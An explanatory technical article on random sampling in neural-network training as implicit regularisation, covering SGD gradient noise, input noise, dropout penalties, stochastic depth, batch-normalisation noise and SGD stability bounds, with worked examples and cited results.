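# Random sampling in neural network training as implicit regularisation, and its effect on the generalisation gap

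## What is sampled during training, and what the generalisation gap measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A large network can match its examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. The traditional remedy is regularisation, usually a penalty on complicated solutions. Training also involves a good deal of randomness. The training program picks random batches of examples, and it may switch off random units or corrupt random parts of the input. This randomness can reduce overfitting even when the training objective includes no penalty. Researchers have studied how this happens and when it fails since the 1990s, and the prevailing opinion has changed more than once.

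### Training loss, test loss and the gap

A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. For a network that chooses among classes, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class, which is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and about 0.69 if it was 0.5. The training loss is the average loss over the examples the network trains on, and the test loss is the average over examples held back from training.

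The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss, for the same model evaluated in the same mode. It can also be measured using error, the share of wrong answers, instead of loss. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, use error and call the difference "generalization error", a term other authors use only for the expected loss on new data. The true gap is defined over all possible data, which nobody can collect. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) therefore distinguishes it from the empirical gap, which is estimated using a finite test set.

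Loss and error can rank training runs differently. *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists five training runs of a small image network that all end with a training error of exactly zero, but with training losses from 0.0733 to 0.0754. The run with the lowest test error, 7.50%, does not have the lowest test loss. These differences are tiny, but they show why a final training accuracy of 100% is little help in comparing two runs.

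### Batches and gradient noise

The gradient of the loss measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) computes the exact gradient over the whole training set for every update, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on a small random batch. The batch size is the number of examples in that batch, and an epoch is one pass over the training set. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so SGD with a batch size of 128 makes 391 updates per epoch, while GD makes one. For a fair comparison of batch sizes, researchers therefore have to state whether they equalised epochs or updates.

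The SGD update splits into a deterministic part and a random part:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ) − η ξₜ

Here w stands for the weights, η for the learning rate (or step size), and ∇L for the gradient over the full training set. The last term, ξ, is the gradient noise, which is the batch gradient minus the full gradient. Its mean is zero because the batch gradient, averaged over every batch that could have been drawn, equals the full gradient. The average SGD step therefore matches the full-gradient step, though individual steps deviate from it slightly.

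A small example shows how gradient noise shrinks as the batch grows. Suppose there is one weight and three training examples, whose gradients at the current weight are 1, 4 and 7. The full gradient is their average, 4. A batch of one example has an error of −3, 0 or +3, so the noise variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. If we draw two examples independently, so that the same one can come up twice, there are nine equally likely draws, with averages 1, 2.5, 4, 2.5, 4, 5.5, 4, 5.5 and 7. The squared errors add up to 27, so the variance is 27/9 = 3. With three independent draws, it is 2.

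The variances of independent draws add, so a sum of B draws has B times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by B to get an average divides the variance by B², which leaves the single-example variance divided by B. The standard deviation, which is the typical size of the noise, therefore falls as one over the square root of B, so quadrupling the batch halves it. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives this scaling in the same way.

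In practice, most training programs shuffle the data and split them into batches, so no example appears twice in a batch. The three possible pairs then average 2.5, 4 and 5.5, and the variance is 1.5, which is a quarter of the original rather than half. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) gives the exact factor for a batch of B out of n examples: (n − B)/(B(n − 1)) in place of 1/B. It reaches zero when the batch is the whole training set, which is GD. For 128 images out of 50,000, the correction is about a quarter of one per cent, so the simple rule is good enough unless the batch is a sizeable fraction of the data. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, note that the correction applies to training that reuses a fixed dataset. When every batch consists of fresh data, the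 factor is exactly 1/B, provided the noise is defined as the deviation from the gradient over the whole data source. With many weights, the noise is larger in some directions than in others, in proportions that depend on the data and the loss. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman also note that a larger batch shrinks the noise without changing these proportions.

### What else can be random

Examples are only one of the things that a training program can sample:

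- Examples: each update uses a random batch, so the gradient depends on which examples happen to be in it.
- Units or layers: dropout sets randomly chosen unit outputs to zero during training and uses all units afterwards, and related methods skip whole layers.
- Input values or tokens: the program adds noise to pixels, crops images at random, or masks some of the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a language model reads.
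- Labels: now and then the program replaces the correct answer with a random one.
- Parts of a graph: a network that works on graphs, such as molecules or social networks, sees a random subset of the nodes or links at each update.

In every case the program makes new random draws throughout training, unlike randomness that is drawn once and then fixed. Zhang and colleagues, for example, replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones, and networks could memorise them only because they stayed the same from epoch to epoch.

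Each kind of sampling has a deterministic counterpart, which uses the same model and data without the random element. For batch sampling this is full-batch gradient descent, and for dropout it is the same network with the dropout rate set to zero.

### Implicit and explicit regularisation

Explicit regularisation is a penalty or constraint deliberately added to training. The standard example is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly towards zero at each update. Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a penalty changes the objective, while step sizes, the starting point and the stopping time change the path through the space of weights. It counts sampling noise among the implicit influences.

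A model with two weights and a single training example shows such a preference. Suppose the model fits the example exactly whenever the weights add up to 2, as (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) do. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both weights by equal amounts at every step, so it can only arrive at (1, 1), which is also the solution with the smallest norm, or length. Zhang and colleagues make the general argument for linear models trained with SGD. They also report that, on a set of handwritten digits, a change in preprocessing raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error, so a small norm is at best a partial explanation of good generalisation.

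The two-weight example involves no randomness, so it shows that gradient descent has an implicit bias even without sampling. An experiment on sampling therefore needs a deterministic counterpart as a control, to separate the effect of the noise from that of gradient descent itself.

Experiments on interpolation motivated much of the search for implicit effects. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, so that the training loss is zero. A network with enough weights can interpolate in many ways, and some of these solutions generalise far better than others.

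Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 using SGD and no explicit regularisation. It classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When trained on random labels with the same settings, it again matched every training label, but its test accuracy was only 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes. Random cropping and weight decay raised test accuracy with the true labels to 89.05%, so explicit regularisation helped, but it was not the main reason the network generalised. Batch noise was present in both runs, so whatever it contributes to generalisation, it does not stop a network from memorising random labels.

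Solutions that fit the training data equally well can also differ in sharpness, which is how fast the training loss rises when the weights are perturbed. Researchers usually measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Many explanations of SGD's effect are based on the idea that noise steers training away from sharp solutions and towards flat ones.

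Researchers disagree about whether dropout is explicit or implicit regularisation. Zhang and colleagues class it as explicit, like weight decay, while Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, class it as implicit, like small batches and early stopping. The latter group uses a practical working definition, looking for the penalty whose gradient would account for any difference between the weight updates and the gradient of the loss. To check the estimate, they remove the feature in question, retrain with the estimated penalty, and see whether this produces the same model.

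Dropout is best treated as a border case between explicit and implicit regularisation. Engineers add its noise on purpose, but they don't write a penalty into the loss. Batch noise, by contrast, is a by-product of reducing the computation needed for gradients. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separate two effects. Dropout changes the average loss that training minimises, which they call its explicit effect, and it also makes each update fluctuate around that average, much as a small batch does. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) goes further towards the explicit side by rewriting dropout as a deterministic penalty.

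### A smaller gap is not always a better model

The gap is easy to misread. Consider three invented models, identical except for the amount of noise in their training:

| Training | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Moderate noise | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Too much noise | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The model with too much noise has by far the smallest gap and the worst test loss. It does about equally badly on training data and new data because it has learned little from either. The test loss is the training loss plus the gap. Noise tends to raise the training loss and lower the gap, so it improves the test loss only if the gap falls by more than the training loss rises. Moderate noise raises the training loss by 0.08 and lowers the gap by 0.13, which reduces the test loss by 0.05, while too much noise raises the training loss by 0.38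 and lowers the gap by 0.28, which increases the test loss by 0.10.

In *Weight Expansion*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022) trained the image network VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and found that the generalisation gap fell from 0.86 without dropout to 0.51, 0.30 and 0.16 at dropout rates of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45. They did not test higher rates because a rate close to 1 gives a small gap but a useless model. A small gap indicates a good network only if training accuracy is high, an assumption that *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* states explicitly.

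*Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) includes a case in which dropout roughly halved the generalisation gap but raised the test loss. A network that predicts what happens next in a car-racing game had a training loss of 2.36 and a test loss of 3.10 without dropout, and 3.19 and 3.57 with it, so the gap fell from 0.74 to 0.38. The size of this reduction is uncertain because dropout may still have been active when the training loss was recorded. That would explain why, in a second environment from the same experiment, the model with dropout had a higher loss on its training data (0.93) than on the test data (0.91).

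### Switching the noise off, and repeating the run

The training and test losses must both be measured with the model's noise switched off. Suppose that the moderate-noise model in the table uses dropout, and that its training loss is 0.28 with units missing and 0.10 with all of them in place. Comparing 0.28 with the test loss of 0.30 gives a gap of 0.02, when the true gap is 0.20. This mistake is easy to make with standard software. According to the documentation of Keras, a library for building neural networks, the displayed training loss includes the effect of dropout and of any weight penalty, while the test loss does not. The displayed training loss is also an average over an epoch during which the weights were changing. Both problems can be avoided by freezing the weights and then running the training and test sets through the finished model in the same way.

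Evaluation mode, the software setting that turns dropout off, can also give misleading losses. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published network that predicts how a simulated scene will change. The loss on held-out data swung so wildly that Singh believed for a week that the training had failed. Singh then scored one saved model in both modes on both training and held-out data, and found that the apparent gap came almost entirely from the mode. In training mode, the loss was 0.0149 on training data and 0.0151 on held-out data. In evaluation mode, it was 4.55 and 4.60.

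Batch normalisation caused the high held-out loss. This layer rescales signals using the current batch's statistics during training and stored averages afterwards, and the stored averages were out of date. Recomputing them over 100 to 200 training batches, without changing any weights, reduced the held-out loss from 4.60 to 0.0086. Scoring the same data in both training and evaluation modes is a quick way to detect the problem, though some difference between the modes is normal if the network uses dropout.

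Comparing deterministic training with noisy training takes several runs of each, because two runs that differ only in their random seed end at different test losses. The seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws, including the initial weights, the order of the examples and the dropout masks. Full-batch GD also varies with the seed, since its initial weights are random. If the deterministic model's test loss is between 0.34 and 0.36 over five seeds and the noisy model's is between 0.29 and 0.31, the noise has probably helped. If both range from 0.25 to 0.45, a single pair of runs could have favoured either model. Fixing the seed does not remove all the variation. According to the Keras documentation, graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

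Singh, whose figures all come from a single seed, reports that one trained model did better on a certain class of planning tasks by 39.1 percentage points, with a p-value of 3.4 × 10⁻⁸. On another trained model, the difference was −6.4 points. The p-value reflected variation between tasks for one model, so testing that model on more tasks would not have revealed the variation between models. The same problem arises when models differ only in their seed, although these two differed in other ways too.

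## Noise on inputs and units, 1990s to 2020

By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that adding random noise to a network's training inputs could improve its performance on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained this by showing that, when the noise is small, training with it leads to the same network as training on clean inputs with a penalty on how steeply the output changes with the input. This penalty is a form of Tikhonov regularisation. Much of the later theory of dropout follows Bishop's approach of averaging the loss over the noise and examining the extra term that remains.

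### Input noise as a penalty on steep slopes

The training program adds a new random vector to an example each time it presents that example. Intuitively, this smears out each data point and makes it hard to fit exactly. To see the effect on the loss, take a network with one input x, one output y(x) and a target t, and use the squared error as the loss. Let ε be Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

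y(x + ε) ≈ y + ε y′ + ½ ε² y″

where y′ is the slope of the output at x and y″ is its curvature. Subtracting t, squaring, and dropping every term with more than two factors of ε gives

(y − t)² + 2ε(y − t)y′ + ε²[(y′)² + (y − t)y″]

Averaging over the noise turns ε into 0 and ε² into σ², so the expected loss is

(y − t)² + σ²(y′)² + σ²(y − t)y″

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second penalises steep slopes. With σ = 0.1, a slope of 3 adds 0.09 to the loss and a slope of 30 adds 9. With several inputs, each contributes its squared slope.

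The third term can be negative, so it makes a poor penalty. Webb had already derived a formula of this kind in 1993, and Bishop showed that the third term hardly matters at the end of training. The network that minimises the expected loss outputs the average target for each input, plus a correction of order σ². Individual targets can be far from the output, but the differences y − t largely cancel, leaving an average of order σ² and making the whole third term of order σ⁴. Bishop's paper prints an extra factor of one half on this term, which doesn't matter once the term drops out.

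One condition of the argument is that the noise must be small compared with the distance over which the function bends. Suppose the output is 0 at a training point, where the target is also 0, but jumps to 1 at a distance of 0.2. The slope and curvature at the point are both zero, so the formula gives no penalty. But noise with σ = 0.1 carries the input across the jump about 2.3% of the time, which adds 0.023 to the expected squared error.

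The network must also be flexible enough to fit the average target, and training must get close to the minimum. Bishop worked in the limit of large datasets, where there are many targets to average over. If each input occurs only once, its average target is its only target, and the third term vanishes only if the network nearly interpolates the data.

Bishop's result concerns the minimum of the expected loss, not the path that training takes. Individual updates still fluctuate with the noise, and in the 1990s this looked like a drawback. Reed, Marks and Oh pointed out in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (1992) that the examples must be presented many more times to average out the noise. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop compared noise with early stopping and explicit penalties, and recommended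 explicit penalties for most practical purposes.

### How dropout works

Dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, applies noise to the hidden units inside the network as well as to the inputs. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the procedure in full. Let p be the probability of keeping a unit, so that the dropout rate is 1 − p. Each update then has four steps:

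1. For each example in the batch, the program draws a 0 or a 1 for every unit, with probability p of a 1, and multiplies the unit's output by it. The set of draws is the example's mask.
2. It runs the example through the thinned network that remains and computes the loss.
3. It computes the gradient through the same thinned network. Weights attached to a dropped unit get a gradient of zero from this example.
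4. It averages the gradients over the batch and updates the weights, which all the thinned networks share.

After training, the program uses all the units, so each layer would receive stronger signals than it did in training. To correct for this, the program multiplies the weights leaving each unit by p, the probability of keeping a unit during training. Suppose a unit has an output of 4, an outgoing weight of 0.5 and p = 0.8. During training it sends a signal of 2 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 1.6. After training, the weight is reduced to 0.4, so the unit always sends 1.6. The program can instead divide the surviving outputs by p during training and leave the weights unchanged afterwards, which has the same effect. The correction matches each unit's average signal, but it does not exactly match the average output of a network with several nonlinear layers.

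Srivastava and colleagues usually kept half of the hidden units and 80% of the inputs. Their results, which included some of the best of the time, made dropout a standard method:

| Task | Test error without dropout | Test error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers in street photographs (SVHN) | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| Small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 43.48% | 37.20% |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 23.4% | 21.8% |
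| Newswire articles by topic (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

Some of these pairs are not strict comparisons with a deterministic counterpart, because the networks differ in more than the dropout rate. A cleaner test used one architecture on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tuned each regulariser separately. Adding dropout to an explicit regulariser still reduced the test error, from 1.35% to 1.05% with a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights, and from 1.62% to 1.25% with a standard squared-weight penalty.

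The benefit of dropout depended on the amount of training data. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on only 100 or 500 digits, dropout gave no improvement, because the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise. With more data the gain grew, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem. They suggested the same reason for the small improvement on the Reuters articles, which provided more than 200,000 training examples. Keeping too few units caused underfitting, with high error on both training and test data.

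### An exact penalty for linear regression

In linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, the effect of dropout on the expected loss can be worked out exactly. Suppose that the program drops inputs at random and divides the surviving ones by p. The contribution of feature j to the prediction is then wⱼxⱼ/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is wⱼxⱼ, the same as without dropout. Its mean square is p(wⱼxⱼ/p)² = wⱼ²xⱼ²/p, and subtracting the squared mean gives the variance:

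wⱼ²xⱼ²/p − wⱼ²xⱼ² = ((1 − p)/p) wⱼ²xⱼ²

The program drops features independently, so these variances add up. The expected squared error of any random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. For one example, the expected loss is therefore

(t − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

For a whole dataset, both parts are summed over the examples. Unlike Bishop's formula, this one is exact for any amount of dropout.

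With feature values of 2 and 1, weights of 1 and 3, and a target of 6, the prediction without dropout is 5 and the squared error is 1. With p = 0.5, dropout doubles each surviving input, so the features contribute 4 and 6 when present. The four equally likely predictions are 0, 4, 6 and 10, with squared errors of 36, 4, 0 and 16, which average 14. The formula also gives 14, by adding 1 × (1² × 2² + 3² × 1²) = 13 to the original error of 1. With p = 0.8, the factor multiplying the bracket falls from 1 to 0.25, and the expected loss falls to 4.25.

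The dropout penalty resembles weight decay, but it scales each squared weight by the squared size of its feature. Changing a length from metres to centimetres multiplies the feature by 100 and divides the matching weight by 100, so the dropout penalty stays the same. An ordinary penalty on squared weights would shrink by a factor of 10,000 for that feature.

The penalty also changes which solution is best. In the earlier example with two weights that had to add up to 2, gradient descent reached (1, 1), one of many exact fits. If both inputs are 1 and the program drops each with probability one half, the expected loss is (2 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂². Its minimum is at (⅔, ⅔), where the prediction is only 4/3. Like gradient descent, dropout spreads the weight evenly over the two features, but it fits the training data less closely because smaller weights reduce the penalty.

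### Logistic regression and rare features

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the analysis to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. A logistic model turns a weighted sum of features into the probability that an example belongs to a class. In its loss, the true label appears only as a multiplier of the weighted sum. Dropout leaves the average of that sum unchanged, so the penalty it adds to the expected loss doesn't depend on the labels. Wager and colleagues therefore estimated the penalty from unlabelled as well as labelled documents, which improved document classification.

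The exact penalty is hard to interpret, so they approximated it to second order, as Bishop had done. With p again the probability of keeping a feature, the result is

½ × ((1 − p)/p) × Σ q(1 − q) xⱼ² wⱼ²

where the sum runs over all examples and features. The new factor, q(1 − q), is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when q is 0.99. With p = 0.5, a feature of 1 and a weight of 2, the penalty from one example is 0.5 if the model is undecided and about 0.02 if it is 99% sure. The approximation is good for most of training, but it underestimates the true penalty when predictions are very confident.

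If a feature is absent from an example, xⱼ = 0 and the feature adds nothing to the penalty for that example. A rare word can therefore have a large weight and add little to the total penalty, if the model is confident whenever the word occurs. Ordinary weight decay penalises a large weight by the same amount regardless of how rare the feature is.

Wager and colleagues tested this prediction in a simulation with 75 training examples. Only 50 features were useful, and each was active in just 4% of examples. The other 1,000 features were useless and always active. On test examples with at least one useful feature active, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with a squared-weight penalty, both tuned to their best settings. Over all test examples, accuracy was 55% with dropout and 53% with the penalty. They designed the simulation to suit dropout, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show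 how often real data have this structure.

### Competing explanations

Srivastava and colleagues offered two explanations of their own. The first is that dropout averages many models. A network with n units that can be dropped contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, which is about a million for 20 units. Averaging the predictions of different models usually improves them, and the full network with scaled-down weights approximates such an average with little computation. To check this, they sampled thinned networks for each MNIST test image and averaged their predictions. It took about 50 samples to match the scaled network, and further samples brought little improvement. This shows that the scaled network approximates the average well, but not that averaging is why dropout generalises well.

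Their other explanation is that dropout prevents co-adaptation, in which units rely on specific other units to correct their mistakes. Co-adapted units can fit the training data but fail on new data. Because dropout can remove any unit, each has to be useful in many different combinations. As evidence, they compared two small networks trained to reproduce images of digits. With dropout, individual units responded to recognisable strokes, edges and spots, while without it most units responded to no obvious pattern. However, the two networks reproduced test images about equally well, so the cleaner features brought no measurable gain in generalisation in this experiment.

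The third account, that dropout is a data-dependent penalty, has the firmest mathematical support, but the exact results are for simple models. It is also somewhat at odds with the co-adaptation account. Wager and colleagues note that the penalty favours a rare feature only if it works together with other features to produce a confident prediction, which is a form of co-adaptation.

The explanations overlap, since a loss averaged over thinned networks equals an ordinary loss plus a penalty. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) adds another interpretation of the penalty by showing that, for generalised linear models, dropping features gives the best strategy in a game against an adversary who corrupts the data. None of the penalty results account for the fact that each update in real training uses a single random mask, not the average over all masks.

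### Separating the penalty from the noise in the updates

Wei and colleagues isolated this remaining effect by drawing several dropout masks for each example and averaging the losses before each update. Using k masks keeps the expected loss the same as in ordinary dropout but divides the variance that dropout adds to the gradient by k. If only the expected loss mattered, the number of masks would not affect the final model.

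They trained LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one token at a time, on two small collections of text: Penn Treebank, with about 0.9 million tokens, and WikiText-2, with about 2.1 million. The batch size stayed the same, so the noise from sampling examples did too. The results are perplexities, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 100 corresponds to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. These are the best values on held-out validation data:

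| Training | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Dropout, 32 masks averaged | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Ordinary dropout, one mask | 73.76 | 90.97 |

Taking logarithms converts the perplexities back to losses, which are easier to divide between the two effects. On Penn Treebank, the change in expected loss lowered the validation loss by about 0.32, and the noise in the updates lowered it by a further 0.19. On WikiText-2 the reductions were 0.38 and 0.08. The change in expected loss had the larger effect on both datasets, though the noise accounted for more than a third of the total on Penn Treebank. Averaging 32 masks still leaves a little noise, so the noise's actual contribution is slightly larger than these figures.

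Averaging over masks might have harmed training in some way unrelated to noise. To rule this out, Wei and colleagues put the missing noise back. They computed the gradient with each of two independent masks and added a scaled version of the difference between the two gradients to the averaged gradient. This difference averages zero, so it does not alter the expected loss. With four masks and the noise restored, the model did as well as with ordinary dropout.

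They also derived replacements for both effects. Their penalty measures how strongly the network's outputs react to each hidden unit, scaled by the square of that unit's activation. Like the logistic penalty, it gives the most weight to outputs whose predicted probability is not close to 0 or 1. On Penn Treebank, this penalty alone reached a perplexity of 84.52, and adding artificial gradient noise lowered it to 72.99, slightly better than dropout. A version that treated all outputs equally reached only 108.76, not much better than the 112.04 of tuned weight decay. Much of dropout's effectiveness in these models therefore comes from the weighting by confidence.

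The benefit of noisy updates disappeared on a much larger dataset. On WikiText-103, with about 103 million tokens, a transformer reached a perplexity of 29.45 without regularisation, 23.39 with ordinary dropout, and 23.14 with four dropout masks averaged to reduce the noise. Dropout still helped a good deal, but all of its benefit came from changing the expected loss. When Wei and colleagues used a fifth of the data, four masks did worse than one (47.40 against 46.05), so a small benefit from the noise returned.

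There is still no full theory of dropout combined with SGD. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that most earlier work studied the two separately and that there was little theory of them together.

### Skipping layers and noisy batch statistics

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, applied the idea of dropout to whole blocks of layers. They used residual networks, in which each block computes a change and adds it to its input, so the signal passes through a skipped block unaltered. For each batch, the program skips blocks at random, with a probability that rises from near zero at the first block to one half at the last. A network with 54 blocks thus trains with about 40 active on average. At test time all the blocks are active, and the program multiplies each block's change by the probability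 that the block was kept during training.

On CIFAR-10, stochastic depth reduced the test error of a 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25%, and that of a 1,202-layer network by more, from 6.67% to 4.91%. It brought no gain on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The error there was 21.98% with stochastic depth and 21.78% without it. Regularisation may not explain all of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Skipping blocks also shortens the path that gradients travel, and Huang and colleagues measured stronger gradients in the early layers, which make very deep networks easier to train.

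They also found that ordinary dropout gave practically no improvement in their 110-layer networks, which used batch normalisation. One possible reason is that batch normalisation adds noise of its own, because the output for one image depends on which other images are in the batch. If a layer normalises over N independent examples, the batch mean it subtracts from each signal fluctuates by about 1/√N of the signal's standard deviation, or 0.25 of it for 16 examples and about 0.06 for 256.

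Changing the batch size normally changes both the strength of this noise and the gradient noise. Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018), in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning*, separated the two on CIFAR-10. They computed the loss on batches of 32 images throughout, but took the normalisation statistics either from those 32 images or from 1,024. Validation accuracy was 93.0% with the noisier statistics and 92.4% with the more stable ones, each with an uncertainty of 0.3 points.

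A small effect is plausible because layers that process images average over many positions as well as over examples. In the measured network, the random rescaling had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.07. By comparison, dropout with p = 0.5 multiplies each signal by 0 or 2, which gives a standard deviation of 1.

Normalising over fewer examples increases this noise, but it also widens a mismatch between training and testing. During training, each example influences the statistics that normalise it, while at test time the statistics are fixed. Kosson, Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, kept the noise and removed most of the mismatch by taking each example's noise from a randomly drawn group of other examples. This gave better test accuracy than normalising over small groups directly. It also helped networks with layer normalisation, which has no batch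 noise, so the noise can be useful without batch normalisation.

### Dropout that improves the fit

In all these accounts, noise makes the training data harder to fit, and the benefit comes from less overfitting. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, found a case in which dropout improved the fit. They trained ViT-T, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet, using dropout only in the first part of training and then switching it off. The results are averages over three seeds:

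| Training | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 73.9% | 3.443 |
| Dropout throughout | 67.9% | 3.885 |
| Dropout early, then off | 74.3% | 3.394 |

Dropout throughout training hurt this model badly, while early dropout raised the test accuracy slightly and lowered the training loss. The networks in the first and last rows both finish training without dropout, so their training losses are comparable. The gain in accuracy is only 0.4 points, but it is larger than the average standard deviation between seeds, about 0.14 points, and three other small architectures also improved with early dropout or early stochastic depth.

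Liu and colleagues trace the improvement to gradient noise. They compared the direction of each batch's gradient with that of the gradient over the whole training set. With dropout, the batch gradients pointed closer to the full gradient than without it for roughly the first 1,000 updates, and further from it afterwards. Dropout slightly biases the gradients because they come from thinned networks, but early in training it also makes them vary less from batch to batch, which outweighs the added bias.

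If this explanation is right, early dropout should help less with larger batches, since their gradients are already close to the full gradient. Liu and colleagues did find that the improvement was consistent at smaller batch sizes and disappeared at 8,192 images per batch. So for a short period, random sampling of units can partly cancel the effect of random sampling of examples instead of adding to it.

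Larger models behaved more as the overfitting account predicts. Early dropout did not improve ViT-B, and removing stochastic depth lowered its training loss from 2.817 to 2.255 but also its test accuracy from 81.6% to 77.0%. The best schedule was the reverse of the one for small models, with stochastic depth off for the first 50 epochs and then on, and it raised the accuracy to 82.3%.

The best dropout rate in these experiments fell as the dataset grew or the model shrank, and in some cases it was zero. Rates in common practice had also fallen, from 0.5 in 2012 to about 0.1 in many later transformers, and some models trained on very large datasets used no dropout. Language models trained in a single pass over their data are an extreme case of this trend, but overfitting is a problem again for those that must repeat their data.

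## How much one training example can change the result, 2015 to 2026

Almost all training uses random batches, whereas dropout and input noise are optional. One way to study the effect of random batches is to examine how much the trained model depends on any single example. Training has algorithmic stability if replacing one example barely changes the model's losses. In that case, the model cannot have memorised much about individual examples, and the generalisation gap is small. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) that SGD is stable under certain conditions, using a definition that Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in 2002.

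### From stability to the gap

A training algorithm is uniformly stable if, for every dataset, replacing one example changes the expected loss on any possible example by at most some small amount. The expectation is over the algorithm's random draws, such as the order of the batches. An algorithm that always returns the same weights, regardless of the data, is perfectly stable but useless. One that stores the training set as a lookup table is unstable, because it can only guess the answer for an example that has been replaced.

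Comparing two models shows why stability limits the generalisation gap. The first is trained on a dataset that includes a particular photograph, and the second on the same dataset with that photograph replaced by a new one. The first model's loss on the original photograph is part of its training loss. The second model was not trained on that photograph, so its loss on it equals, on average, its test loss. Stability means that these two losses are close. Averaging over all the examples that could have been replaced shows that the expected gap is no larger than the stability limit.

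### Two coupled runs of SGD

Hardt and colleagues compare two runs of SGD on datasets of N examples that differ in only one position. Both runs start from the same weights and draw the same positions in the same order, one example per step, so their weights are identical until they draw the position where the datasets differ. The proof tracks the distance between the two sets of weights from then on.

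At each step, both runs draw an example that they share with probability 1 − 1/N. If the loss on that example is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, a small enough step cannot push the runs further apart. For the loss ½β(w − a)², whose slope changes at the rate β, a step of size η multiplies the distance between the runs by |1 − ηβ|, which is at most 1 when η is at most 2/β. With β = 1, a step of size 0.5 shrinks a distance of 0.2 to 0.1, while a step of size 3 doubles it to 0.4.

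With probability 1/N, the runs draw the position where their datasets differ. If no example's gradient is ever longer than L, each run moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL. The expected growth per step is then 2ηL/N. Adding this up over all steps gives the expected distance at the end, and multiplying by L converts a distance between weights into a difference in loss:

expected gap ≤ (2L²/N) × (sum of the step sizes)

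This bound requires the loss on every example to be convex and β-smooth, with gradient norms of at most L, and every step size to be at most 2/β. It holds whether examples are drawn independently or in shuffled passes. The limit on gradients excludes ordinary squared error over unrestricted weights, because its gradient grows with the error. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) removes that limit by using an average measure of stability instead of a worst-case one.

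Suppose L = 1 and N = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. One pass at a learning rate of 0.01 takes 50,000 steps, whose sizes add up to 500, so the gap is at most 2 × 500/50,000 = 0.02. Over ten passes at a rate of 0.1, the step sizes add up to 50,000 and the bound is 2. This bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1, because the gap cannot exceed 1.

The dataset size cancels out of both calculations. For K passes at a constant learning rate η, the bound is 2L²ηK, so more data tightens it only if the learning rate falls as the dataset grows. But very small steps leave the training loss high. For smooth convex problems, Hardt and colleagues found a step size that balances the two effects. With it, the guaranteed test loss approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√N even after many passes, so repeating the data need not do any harm.

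### The same bound without any randomness

Full-batch GD obeys the same bound. It uses the replaced example at every step, but that example contributes only 1/N of the average gradient. The rest of the gradient cannot increase the distance between the two runs, because an average of smooth convex losses is also smooth and convex. The distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/N per step, which is also the bound on expected growth under SGD.

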